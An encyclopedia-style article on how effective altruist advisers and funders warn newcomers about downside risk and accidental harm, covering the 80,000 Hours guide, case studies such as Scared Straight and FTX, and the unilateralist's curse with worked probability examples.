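# Downside-risk warnings in effective altruist career advice and project funding

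## Effective altruism's advisers, funders and founders

Effective altruism is a social movement and research field whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Since about 2018, career advisers and grantmakers in the movement have warned newcomers that a well-meant project can leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried it. They call the chance of this outcome the project's "downside risk", and they call damage from the unforeseen effects of trying to do good "accidental harm". Advisers have pressed the warning hardest in young fields such as AI safety, which works to prevent catastrophes from advanced artificial intelligence. Critics reply that the warning kept able people from starting projects the field needed.

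The case for effective altruism rests on the claim that some charities help far more people than others with the same resources. *What is effective altruism?*, a standard introduction to the movement, says some help 100 or even 1,000 times as many. If the gaps are anywhere near that large, choosing where to give or work matters far more than giving a little more or working a little harder. Effective altruists usually compare problems by their importance, their tractability (how far extra work would help) and their neglectedness (how little other people already do about them).

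Many of them are also longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. They reason that people not yet born matter as much as people alive today, that there may be vastly more of them, and that present choices can affect how their lives go, or whether they live at all. Anyone who accepts this will give great weight to risks of human extinction, which would prevent all later generations from existing.

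The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours has ranked AI first among the world's problems since 2016, and announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would put its proactive effort there. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In its current strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) expects AI systems that can do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks by 2040 and perhaps much sooner, and it describes the 2040 date as deliberately conservative. Such systems could help a small group seize power or design weapons, or could pursue goals of their own against human interests. Only a few thousand people work on the problem, and governments and companies are still forming the laws and norms that will govern the technology, so one more capable person could make an unusual difference.

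The warnings arise because one person can change the course of a very small field, for better or worse. 80,000 Hours wrote in *New article*, its October 2018 announcement of a guide to accidental harm, that neglected, large-scale problems are "precisely the problems where people can do the most damage". People who join a field early have a disproportionate influence on its reputation and on who else joins, and some of their first decisions are hard to undo.

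### The organizations

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit founded in 2011, publishes free career advice and had spoken one-on-one with more than 7,500 people by early 2026. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the EA Global conferences, supports local groups and moderates the Effective Altruism Forum, according to Giving What We Can's *Centre for Effective Altruism*. CEA also runs EA Funds, a platform that passes donations on to projects.

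Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in 2017 (GiveWell 2017) and renamed itself Coefficient Giving (2025) ten years after it started funding AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), one of the EA Funds, specialized in small, early and speculative projects until it closed in 2026 and was succeeded by the Transformative AI Fund. According to EA Funds, the LTFF made more than 820 grants from 2017 onward, worth just under $35 million in all, or a little over $40,000 each on average. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes grant rounds in which a panel of recommenders evaluates the applications. Most of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

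These organizations are closely tied. Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' biggest funder, and 80,000 Hours and CEA were both part of the umbrella group Effective Ventures until April 2025. A newcomer who takes advice from one organization and money from another may be dealing with people who know each other well. That makes it easier for information about a risky project to be shared, and also for one unfavorable opinion to spread.

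### Failing and doing harm

Whether a project helps or harms depends on its counterfactual impact, the effective altruist term for the difference between what happens with the project and what would have happened without it. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, published by 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a bystander who pushes paramedics aside to perform CPR on an injured stranger. The stranger survives with permanent spinal damage, but the paramedics would have brought about a full recovery. The bystander appears to have rescued the stranger, but the counterfactual impact is a spinal injury. Similarly, a fundraiser who brings in £1,000 for one charity may only have drawn it away from another, in which case the world gains only if the first charity uses the money better than the second would have.

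Nobody knows beforehand how a project will turn out, so a second idea is necessary. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Expected value theory* works through two imaginary drugs. The first succeeds in 60% of cases, gives the patient one extra year of good life when it does, and has no effect when it fails:

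0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 years

The second succeeds in only 40% of cases but gives two years. When it fails, it costs the patient half a year:

0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.5 years

At equal cost, the first drug is the better choice. An evaluator who overlooked the harm and counted every failure as zero would have scored the second drug at 0.8 and picked it. The choice depends on how bad the harm is. If each failure of the second drug took away less than a third of a year, it would beat the first. If each took away more than a year and a third, patients would do better with no drug at all. Between those two points, the second drug does more good than harm but is still the wrong choice when the first is available.

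So a project can carry a downside risk and still be well worth doing. But if patients who take the second drug would otherwise have taken the first, the second drug's counterfactual value is 0.5 minus 0.6 years, a loss of a tenth of a year per patient, even though on average it helps the people who take it.

Most failures have a value near zero. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, a guide that 80,000 Hours announced in 2018 and has since revised, gives the example of a novelist who finds no publisher and has wasted some time. Harmful projects have a value below zero, and the guide reserves its strongest caution for a "big negative", by which 80,000 Hours means setting back a whole field or making matters much worse.

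The line between projects that merely fail and projects that do harm is less sharp than it looks. A project that fails quietly still uses up a grant and some people's working years, and if those would have gone to something better, its counterfactual value is negative too. By that strict standard, many ordinary failures would count as harms. The distinction is still useful because a lost grant has a known limit, while damage to a field's reputation or to relations between its members may have no limit that anyone can state in advance.

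A clinical trial can establish that a drug fails in 60% of cases, but no comparable trial can produce such a figure for a new organization, such as a proposed two-person AI policy group. 80,000 Hours acknowledges in *Expected value* that little of its own work involves explicit estimates of this kind, and it recommends rules of thumb and robust arguments in most situations. In practice, assessing downside risk is a matter of judgment, and a good deal depends on who makes that judgment and when.

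### From an idea to a grant

A software engineer who wants to start a small group advising governments on AI may well begin by reading 80,000 Hours. The organization warns that AI policy and strategy might be the riskiest area it recommends, and says people should generally work in a field for one to three years before leading an independent or high-stakes project in it. She might then take a job at an established institute first, move to a safer problem, or give up the plan. Nobody else may ever hear of her decision, so the effect of a warning is hardest to measure at this stage.

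80,000 Hours describes discouraging people from high-value projects as one of its biggest concerns about its own guide, and it expected cautious readers, who need the advice least, to take it most seriously. Max Dalton and Jonas Vollmer raised a similar worry in a 2018 conference talk, *How to avoid accidentally having a negative impact with your project*. They had noticed that listeners tended to reduce any discussion of the subject to "projects are good" or "projects are bad", and they told the audience that they were not advising against doing things. Vollmer added that the same points applied to existing organizations as much as to new ones. Such disclaimers show what the speakers intended, but they are weak evidence of what a nervous listener took away.

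Next the engineer asks for advice. She might book a call with an adviser or show her plan to people already working on AI policy. One reason to ask is the unilateralist's curse: when any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides, so harmful actions happen too often. A warning at this stage can stop her, but it can also lead her to a similar group she could join or a flaw she can fix. She may also mistake a lack of enthusiasm for a prediction of harm. 80,000 Hours tells readers to distinguish the two, and says there is not much reason to drop a project when people who have not thought much about it only doubt its impact.

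The founder then applies for money. Until 2026 she could have applied to the LTFF, which took applications at any time and required no introduction, and its successor does the same. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process has more steps. Its application form is also a request for a "speculation grant", an earlier award that a trusted individual approves and that guarantees the project a place in the full round. Very few applications get into a round without one. The recommenders then evaluate the applications, and the whole round takes six to eight months. A founder without an organization also needs a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity willing to receive the grant for her project.

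At this point the grantmaker judges the risk, and can refuse to fund the engineer's group for fear of harm, however good its prospects are. The engineer cannot simply overrule a grantmaker as she could a skeptical adviser. A grantmaker may also consider risks to the funder itself. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's departing head wrote that a meaningful share of the grants he was most excited about were legally complex or created reputational risks for CEA and effective altruism. Over time he adjusted what he was willing to consider to suit CEA's operations. He thought this was a reasonable tradeoff for CEA, but he no longer wanted to make it himself. An applicant can lose a grant because of concern for the host charity's legal position, even if the grantmaker doesn't think the project would harm the world.

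A refusal affects the smallest projects most. EA Funds, explaining its new fund, wrote that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot runs at all, and that many institutional funders do not make grants of that size. Delay can have the same result as refusal, since an applicant with rent to pay may take a secure job or a place in a doctoral program while she waits. If the engineer's group never appears, the cause might be a warning she read, a grantmaker's fear of harm, a weak plan or a slow reply. Anyone who wants to blame caution for missing projects has to separate these causes.

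### The dispute

Both sides accept that some projects do harm and that some good ones never start. Defenders of the warnings argue that in a small and unsettled field, one bad project can damage everyone's work, and the damage can last long after the project closes. They consider newcomers poorly placed to foresee this. 80,000 Hours reports that people new to high-stakes areas often neglect one or two of the main risks, as its own founders did. Defenders see a few conversations beforehand as a small burden by comparison, and think a founder who still wants to go ahead will probably have a better plan. Critics argue that too much caution also harms the whole field, because it can keep useful organizations from starting, and their absence is easy to miss. They think that the warnings deter conscientious people more than reckless ones, favor those who already know the advisers and funders, and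 let a few individuals block work that others would support. They also think the movement is short of the means to correct such mistakes. The EA Forum's *Constraints on effective altruism* lists both risk tolerance and vetting (judging whom and what to fund) among the resources in limited supply.

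## How well-meant projects are said to cause accidental harm

Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel's October 2018 guide for 80,000 Hours is the fullest account of how good intentions go wrong in effective altruism, and it describes six ways to cause accidental harm. Eleven days later, Dalton and Vollmer made many of the same points in their London conference talk and added a few ideas. All four worked inside the movement and drew mostly on its short history, so their lists are largely plausible mechanisms with an anecdote or two as evidence.

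### The six routes

A founder may lack the skill or judgment for the job. 80,000 Hours gives its own early years as an example, when its founders hired too quickly, spread themselves too thin and put effort into marketing before they had a service people wanted. They think most of these mistakes only slowed them down. People new to work on preventing human extinction can make more harmful mistakes. For example, someone who learns that a new technology could be used as a weapon may try to alert the public so that politicians act, but end up giving the idea to people who would use it. Effective altruists call this an information hazard.

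Poor judgment also includes picking fights. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis realized that doctors could save patients by washing their hands, and infections on his unit fell sharply. After misunderstandings and political conflicts, his colleagues came to regard him as a crank, and the hospital demoted him. Doctors stopped washing their hands, and thousands of patients died over the following decades. 80,000 Hours concludes that he should have explained himself better and stayed on good terms with his colleagues. The story fits poorly with a warning about inexperience, though, because the established doctors were wrong and Semmelweis would have saved nobody by deferring to them.

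The second route is reputational harm, which happens when outsiders judge a whole field by one member's mistakes. 80,000 Hours imagines an enthusiast who visits every millionaire likely to be interested in a new cause before thinking through the objections to it. The donors turn him down and become less willing to meet the next person with a similar project. Mediocre work can do milder harm of the same kind. A résumé with five papers in top journals looks better than one with the same five papers and ten more that nobody would publish, and a promising graduate student may judge a young field by whichever paper she happens to read first. 80,000 Hours says that this worry matters much less in a large field, that work that passes peer review at a respected journal is probably fine, and that a researcher who is unsure can share a draft privately.

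Projects also divert staff and money that might have done more good elsewhere. The danger is greatest when the founder is an unusually good salesperson or exaggerates the results, and when donors cannot tell which projects are best.

The fourth route is through early choices, which can be hard to undo. When 80,000 Hours was new, it promoted "earning to give", taking a well-paid job, often in finance, in order to donate much of the salary. The founders thought this was a good option but were not confident it was the best, and they took the easy publicity it offered. Many people still believe it is the organization's top recommendation, although 80,000 Hours has said several times that most people should not do it. First impressions last because most people give a young organization only a moment's attention and journalists draw on earlier articles. A stated position also attracts supporters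 who agree with it, and they make it harder to change.

The fifth kind of harm is crowding out other people's projects. 80,000 Hours believes that once it had said it would research careers, others in the movement put off starting anything similar. The harm is greatest when the founder never follows through. 80,000 Hours has heard from several people who did not want to start a local effective altruism group because one already existed, but the existing group then became neglected or inactive.

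Finally, newcomers make a field harder to coordinate. People already in it have to find out what each new colleague is doing and whether they can trust her. Ten people who all keep in touch form 45 pairs, and an eleventh person adds ten more. 80,000 Hours therefore sets a higher bar for growing a small cause than might seem natural. Newcomers do more damage if they are dishonest. For example, if one campaigner lies to prevent factory farming, the public may stop believing the others.

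### Fragile fields

80,000 Hours does not think these dangers are equally serious everywhere. It expects them to be concentrated in what it calls fragile fields, and gives six conditions that make a field fragile:

- It has no existing reputation or direction.
- It has poor feedback, so people cannot tell whether they are succeeding.
- Experts do not agree about the problem, and outsiders judge it by the people involved.
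- It is in conflict with another group, which could use one mistake to discredit everyone.
- Its members could do harm by uncovering or spreading sensitive information.
- It is already going unexpectedly well, so a random shock is more likely to hurt than to help.

Global health meets few of these conditions. It is an enormous field with an established reputation, almost everyone accepts it as legitimate, and researchers can often measure whether a program works. 80,000 Hours therefore considers it relatively safe, though people can still do harm there. 80,000 Hours warns most about AI policy, where people dispute whether the problem is real, success is hard to measure, and much of the work is getting groups with conflicting interests to cooperate.

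Each condition makes sense on its own, but 80,000 Hours does not say how many a field must meet or how to weigh them against each other. A field also becomes less fragile as it gains respected journals and experienced staff, so advice from its early days may become too strict. When feedback is too poor to show whether a project is helping, it is also hard for advisers to tell whether they were right to warn people against it.

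### Costs that every new project has

Diverted resources, crowding out and extra coordination each count against almost any new project. A project uses money and people that could have gone elsewhere, its announcement may put off someone with a similar plan, and each new colleague takes up some of the others' time. If these were sufficient reasons to stop, nobody could start anything, and most existing organizations would have to close.

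Whether a project does harm by diverting resources depends on where they would otherwise have gone. Suppose a funder gives equal grants to three projects, which do 10, 6 and 2 units of good. A new project that would do 4 units is below the average of 6, but replacing the weakest project with it would still add 2 units. It would do harm only if it replaced one of the other two. A funder who rejected everything below the average would therefore turn down many worthwhile projects. 80,000 Hours recommends roughly comparing a project with another that might plausibly have received the resources. Its readers in international development often use GiveDirectly for this comparison, a charity that gives cash to poor people and could use much more money.

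Dalton was fairly relaxed about this route. He thought the people a founder asks for money or tries to recruit act as a check, because they also consider whether the project is a good idea. He was happy with the norm that projects should just try to raise funds and hire. Vollmer generally agreed, but made an exception for founders so charismatic that they win support they should not get.

Crowding out does harm only if someone better would otherwise have taken on the work. 80,000 Hours acknowledges the opposite mistake, in which qualified people notice a gap but leave it alone because they think others are handling it, or wait for somebody better. A warning about crowding out could encourage this mistake, and nobody competent would do the work, just as if a bad project had taken the space.

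The risks of poor judgment, reputational harm and lock-in are more useful for telling projects apart, because they depend on how difficult, visible and reversible each project is. The worry about mediocre work could rule out a lot of work if people took it literally, since most work in any field is close to average. 80,000 Hours says this kind of perfectionism can also be a mistake.

### What Dalton and Vollmer added

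Dalton used the term "attention hazard" for projects whose mistakes take up senior people's time. Vollmer thought this especially harmful because the movement was short of managers. Both also warned that ideas lose detail as they pass from person to person. Dalton said that a fairly simple message about careers had turned into "everyone should earn to give", and that by 2018 people were simplifying it to the opposite, "no one should".

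Another addition was "drift", a gradual change in the movement's culture or in what its members work on. Someone may treat a barely sensible project from 2018 as the standard in 2019 and do something slightly less sensible, and after enough years the movement could be doing very ineffective work. Vollmer pointed out that the movement might also shift toward something important that a project had discovered. Drift is therefore a reason to expect harm only if the project is poor to begin with.

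Dalton also argued that side effects are generally more often bad than good. He thought effective altruism was doing unusually well for a social movement, and a random change to something unusually good will probably make it more ordinary, which statisticians call regression to the mean. He had reached this view only during the conference. A couple of days earlier, he had seen no general reason to expect good or bad side effects. The argument is a weak guide to individual projects because founders do not choose them at random, and a founder with a little foresight should do better than chance. If the movement's success was partly luck, it would tend to slip back toward the average even without new projects. The same reasoning would also favor random changes in a field that was doing badly.

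Unlike Wiblin and Lempel, the two speakers also discussed good side effects. Founders learn skills, and when local groups try different approaches, everyone can find out which work best. Dalton considered this information particularly valuable because it is easy to share. A successful global poverty charity makes people feel better about giving to effective charities in general. Lock-in can be good too. A careful person who is among the first to speak about AI safety may influence how others discuss it for years, and will do a lot of good if the next person would have handled it worse. Projects can also bring in people who go on to help elsewhere in the movement.

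These benefits arise in many of the same ways as the harms. One project can raise a small field's reputation as well as lower it, and an early decision can set the field on a better course. Even a failed project may produce a more capable founder and a useful lesson. An adviser who counts only the harmful side effects will therefore underrate new projects, especially in young fields, where side effects of both kinds are largest.

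### Documented and presumed harm

The best-documented case that the advisers cite comes from outside effective altruism. Scared Straight and similar American programs brought teenagers who had broken the law, or seemed likely to, into prisons to meet adult inmates. The organizers hoped to frighten them away from crime. *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino, Hollis-Peel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed nine trials with 946 participants, conducted from 1967 to 1992. Each trial compared teenagers who went on a visit with similar teenagers who did not.

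The reviewers combined official crime records from seven of the trials. The odds of offending were 1.68 times as high among teenagers who had visited a prison as among those who had not, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.20 to 2.36. If 30% of the teenagers who had not visited offended, that ratio would mean about 42% of the visitors did. The odds remained higher among visitors when the reviewers left out one trial with poor randomization and another that had lost many participants. However, a separate analysis of 13 studies, with 1,536 participants, found no significant overall effect on offending and related outcomes.

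Scared Straight is good evidence that a sensible-sounding program can do the opposite of what its founders intend. But any harm fell directly on the teenagers who took part, in a field where researchers could test for it with controlled trials. The program provides little evidence about the danger that most worries 80,000 Hours, which is that one project will set back everyone else's work in a field where no such trial is possible.

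Dalton's example of an attention hazard, Intentional Insights, comes closer. Gleb Tsipursky headed this small outreach group, which tried to popularize effective altruism through articles and social media. In October 2016, Kaufman, Lewis and colleagues published *Concerns with Intentional Insights*, a long record of the group's conduct. They found that it had claimed the support of organizations that had not given it, that its paid contractors had praised its work online without saying who paid them, and that it had inflated its results. One of its documents implied that each article on a partner charity's blog led to more than 600 donations, but the charity estimated that all the articles together had led to two or three. Kaufman and colleagues also credited the group with placing articles about effective altruism in *TIME* and the *Huffington Post*, one of which had brought in two donations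 worth $500 in total.

Kaufman, in *Details Behind the InIn Document* (2016), described a discussion of more than 500 comments, followed by two months of work and about 2,000 edits. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, wrote on behalf of the Centre for Effective Altruism that members had to spend "hundreds of hours" documenting such behavior. Even 400 hours is only ten weeks of full-time work for one person. Some contributors held senior research or grantmaking jobs, which made the hours more valuable than most, but Kaufman says that everyone worked on the document in their spare time, so some of what they gave up was probably leisure.

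The damage to the movement's reputation is largely presumed. MacAskill predicted that if such incidents multiplied, effective altruism might become known for "morally dubious activities for the greater good", or simply for being unpleasant. He offered no evidence that Intentional Insights had already had this effect on outsiders. The case also doesn't fit the idea of accidental harm very well, because misleading claims are a form of misconduct, and a founder does not need years of experience in a field to know that they are wrong. MacAskill was most struck that Tsipursky carried on after many people had told him that his plans were actively harmful, so a warning about side effects would probably not have stopped him. MacAskill proposed a set of principles and a panel to judge serious breaches of them, which is a remedy for someone who ignores advice.

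The earning-to-give label clearly stuck. 80,000 Hours has had to correct it repeatedly, and Dalton described the same confusion. Whether the early publicity did harm overall is much less clear. It may have brought in donors and readers who would never have heard of a more balanced message, and nobody has compared that gain with the harm from the misunderstanding. 80,000 Hours itself admits that lock-in is hard to spot, since nobody can observe what a different choice would have led to. For the same reason, it is hard to show that the first choice was worse.

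The cryptocurrency exchange FTX is by far the largest case. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he was earning to give as an effective altruist. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. 80,000 Hours says the collapse badly damaged the reputation of every cause he had claimed to support.

Surveys support that description best for people within the movement. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that surveys effective altruists, reported in 2024 that trust in CEA, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours was slightly lower than in December 2022, just after FTX collapsed, although the fall for 80,000 Hours might have been due to chance. Some 46% of respondents wanted the community to change more than it already had because of FTX, and 26% disagreed. Outsiders seem to have noticed less. In a survey of students during the winter after the collapse, only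 13 of the 233 who had come across effective altruism mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what the movement was or where they had heard of it. But people may hold a bad opinion without mentioning the reason, and the surveys do not measure the damage among people with influence over policy, such as legislators and journalists, which could be larger.

FTX is strong evidence that one person's conduct can hurt a whole movement, but much weaker evidence for discouraging newcomers from small projects, because Bankman-Fried ran a famous company and did harm by committing fraud. 80,000 Hours similarly says that bigger and more prominent failures do more damage, that larger projects should face more vetting, and that a low-profile project is unlikely to attract much attention if it fails. Vollmer, by contrast, thought in 2018 that reputation was particularly important for small projects, because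 the public might take even one of them as representative of the entire movement. The cases so far fit 80,000 Hours' view better. FTX became a worldwide scandal, while Intentional Insights mostly took up other effective altruists' time.

### The seven remedies

80,000 Hours' first remedy is to rule out any option that might have a very large negative effect and choose the most promising of the rest. It advises this even when a founder estimates that the benefits outweigh the harm, because the estimate is probably wrong and a modest error could reverse the conclusion. It also admits that the options with the largest potential benefits are often those that could do the most harm, so founders considering them need the other six remedies.

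80,000 Hours warns against naive optimization, which means pursuing a single goal so aggressively that everything else suffers. For example, after British hospitals began to face penalties for making patients wait more than four hours, some asked ambulances to drive more slowly, because a longer journey meant a shorter wait at the hospital. A founder can lower this risk by looking for plans that seem good from several points of view, or very good from one and roughly neutral from the others. 80,000 Hours also recommends humility, including consulting informed people in the field before going ahead. It advises people to form their own impression of a plan, but generally to act on the view they hold after considering other people's opinions when the stakes are high.

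The fourth remedy is experience, which is why 80,000 Hours wants newcomers to spend one to three years in a field first. They should consider starting at an established organization that can supervise them. 80,000 Hours allows exceptions for emergencies such as COVID-19, when some people who could help had no time to train first. The rest of the advice is to be honest and cooperative, take more care as the stakes rise, and avoid steps that are hard to reverse, such as a large media campaign or very fast hiring. Someone who campaigns for a major change in government policy needs a lot of vetting, unlike a student who runs a few university events. People who already have the skills and contacts to manage the risks should take on the dangerous projects that others should leave alone.

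Most of these remedies would improve a project without stopping it, but the advice on experience is more likely to keep people out of a field. 80,000 Hours says that people who cannot find training or build a network may do better to "stick to safer problems and methods". Supervised jobs are scarcest in the smallest fields, where another capable person would matter most. A newcomer may fail to get one because other applicants are more talented or because the field has too few managers, but the advice is the same in both cases.

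80,000 Hours has revised the guide since 2018 while keeping the six routes. The original introduction, quoted in the 80,000 Hours announcement, attributed the danger to the importance and neglectedness of the problems its readers chose. The current one adds that people with more influence do more harm when they are wrong. It is also slightly more encouraging to founders, telling readers that they need not keep to "sure things" because a significant impact requires some bets against conventional wisdom. However, a new passage on FTX gives a much more alarming example than earlier readers saw. Giving Compass, a service for donors, reprinted part of an earlier version, which said that people entering especially complicated areas might need "five years or more" before leading projects. The current version says only that it can take longer than three. 80,000 Hours has also removed a paragraph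 about seeking training, mentors and advice before any risky project, though similar advice appears elsewhere in the guide.

Every version of the guide has included Wiblin and Lempel's fear that it would mostly affect readers who were already cautious. Dalton and Vollmer tried to correct for this by telling listeners that they should probably go ahead with their projects if they thought they were unusually likely to coordinate well and notice side effects. Dalton's "slightly glib" version was that being in the room was a good sign. But conscientious listeners tend to doubt that they are unusually careful, so reckless ones may be quicker to believe the advice applies to them.

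## The rule of consulting others before launching a project

A founder who cannot tell whether she is careful or merely confident can ask others about her plan. Effective altruists have a theoretical reason to recommend this, the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several people decides for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) introduced the idea.

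One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the middle of the nineteenth century Australia had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England, expecting that a few could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin's decision was enough to cause this, no matter how many other landowners had decided against importing rabbits.

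### The model

Suppose that N people are considering the same project, whose true value V nobody knows. Each person's estimate equals V plus a random error, and she goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and average out to zero, so nobody leans toward action, and everyone cares only about the common good. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, one person will mistakenly approve a harmful project with probability

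p = 1 − F(−V)

and at least one of the N people will approve it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a project has a true value of −1, and each person's error in estimating it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person approves the project only if her error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one approves is about one half. With ten, it is 1 − 0.841^10, or 82%.

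The danger falls quickly if the project needs more than one person's approval:

| Approvals needed, out of ten people | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 6% |
| 6 (a majority) | 0.2% |

The people in the example judge equally well in every row. The ten people are right on average, but when one approval is enough, the highest estimate determines whether the project goes ahead. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, since the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. Conversely, if any one person can block a project, good projects will fail too often.

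### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough that the group no longer acts too often. They describe three ways to do this.

The most obvious approach is to share information and reasoning before anyone decides. But people may not know who else is considering the same step, the information may be dangerous to share, and they may still disagree after a full discussion.

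Someone who cannot talk to the others can correct her own estimate, much as an experienced bidder offers less than she thinks an item is worth. She asks what the project would be worth if she were the only person in favor of it. Bostrom and colleagues work this out for projects whose values are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Each person should go ahead only when her estimate is above 0.54 if two people could act, or above 1 if four could. With four people using that higher threshold, the project worth −1 would go ahead about 9% of the time instead of 50%. A project worth +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time, because only one of the four estimates has to be above the threshold. However, hardly anyone could calculate this correction for a real organization.

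The remaining approach is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". People can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or act on how they imagine a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would help a lot, since only one person's error would count. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and the following February they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference.

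Bostrom and colleagues do not settle who should have a vote. A vote among those able to carry out a project leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. It may also leave out nearly everyone the project would affect.

### The rule for founders

80,000 Hours turned this theory into a short procedure. A founder shows her project to informed people in the field and tries to reach agreement with them about its value. If a "significant minority" still expects it to do significant harm, she drops it. Elsewhere in the same guide, 80,000 Hours tells readers to hold back when most of their field would disagree. The two standards could easily conflict, since three worried advisers out of ten may be a significant minority but are not a majority.

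In the model, a majority vote is enough to remove the unilateralist's curse, so stopping a project when only a minority of advisers object needs another justification. One is that the worst harms may be much larger than the likely benefits. If so, even a 30% chance that the worried advisers are right could be too high to go ahead. But a founder who follows this stricter standard will also give up more good projects.

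The number of good projects stopped depends on what counts as an objection. The model can show why 80,000 Hours wants founders to separate predictions of harm from mere doubts about impact. Suppose that a significant minority means at least three advisers out of ten, and that the project is a good one, worth +1. If advisers object whenever their estimate falls below zero, they will stop the project 20% of the time. If they object only when their estimate falls below −1, they will stop it about once in 800 cases. Under this stricter rule, they would still stop the project worth −1 about 95% of the time. The exact figures depend on the bar for significant harm and the size of the advisers' errors, but a founder who treats every unenthusiastic response as a warning will lose many good projects for very little extra safety.

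Campaigning for a pause in AI development has drawn both warnings of harm and doubts that it will work. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that governments might regulate AI for reasons unrelated to extinction, which could make it harder to pass rules that would prevent extinction. It adds that hearing that a technology is dangerous might lead governments to invest in it faster. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, complains that effective altruists would not come to her protests and then dismissed the whole approach because the protests were small. Under the consultation rule, campaigners have good reason to cancel if enough informed people predict that the campaign will start an arms race, but little reason to cancel if the prediction is only that few people will turn up.

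The distinction between harmful and mediocre plans is hard to maintain because 80,000 Hours also counts mediocre work and diverted resources as possible harms. An adviser who thinks a plan is mediocre can therefore honestly call it harmful. A founder can find out which she means by asking how the harm would happen and how large it would be.

### How well the model fits a new AI safety group

To get from the model to the rule, one has to assume several things about founders and their advisers:

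- A founder can go ahead without anyone else's agreement.
- People's errors are independent of each other.
- The harm would be hard to undo, and nobody would catch it later.
- Other people's failure to start the project is evidence against it.
- Founders do not already allow for their own optimism.

Founders of organizations seldom act alone. They need colleagues and money, and in 2018 Dalton considered this a useful check. By the table's rough estimate, needing one co-founder from among the ten people lowers the chance that the harmful project goes ahead from 82% to 49%, and needing a funder as well lowers it to 20%. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning on behalf of AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, describes a similar case in which any two advocates can start a movement, which reduces the danger but does not remove it.

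Needing partners is probably a weaker check than these figures imply. A founder can ask people one at a time until somebody agrees, and the people she asks hear her side of the argument first. Some of the actions that most worry the advisers, such as emailing a member of parliament or publishing a technical result, need almost no money or staff, so the check doesn't apply to them.

The assumption that errors are independent is even less realistic. People in AI safety read many of the same guides and often know each other, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. This weakens the curse. If ten possible founders all made the same error, they would all approve or all reject the harmful project, and the chance of a launch would be 16% rather than 82%. But shared errors also make consulting others less effective. Ten advisers who all made the same error would be no more reliable than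 one, and a majority would approve the harmful project 16% of the time instead of 0.2%.

A commenter on another LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, illustrates this with a guru followed by 90% of the population. Whatever the guru favors appears to have overwhelming support, and anyone who disagrees seems to be acting alone, even if all the dissenters reached their view separately. The commenter recommends that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", since a group's judgment is worth following only if its members have thought for themselves. For a founder, objections from three advisers who have all heard about the same senior person's doubts amount to one objection. Funders may also consult that person privately, so the same doubt can count against her again when she applies for funding.

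Founding a group is usually easy to reverse, because if it goes badly the founders can close it after six months and return what remains of the grant. But nobody can withdraw a dangerous technique after publication, and a legislator who has dismissed AI safety campaigners as cranks may not agree to a second meeting. Bostrom and colleagues think the unilateralist's curse is milder for reversible actions but still applies, because people waste effort undoing mistakes and some damage may occur before anyone notices. A technical research group may therefore have more reason to consult others before publishing a particular paper than before forming.

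Later checks matter as well. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but thinks society often has ways of coping with the problem. For example, he thinks a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to catch side effects. Similarly, he argues that most entrepreneurs' ideas will fail and each has good reason to heed the curse, but a market economy depends on people trying ideas that the majority thinks are worthless.

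Armstrong would take the curse most seriously where such protections are missing, which he expects with small risks of disaster, weak regulation and new technologies. He says future AI combines all three. That gives a company about to release a powerful AI system a strong reason for caution. The reason applies less clearly to a small charity that studies such systems or trains people to work on them, since others can check its work before much depends on it. Advising governments falls somewhere in between, because officials hear from many people but may not know enough to recognize bad advice.

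The model of the unilateralist's curse assumes that everyone has considered the project, so anyone who has not started it must have judged it harmful. In practice, people mostly don't start a project because they have never thought of it or are busy with other work. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* sensibly recommends finding out whether others have had the idea and, if so, why they did not act on it, since they may have seen a serious flaw or just lacked the time.

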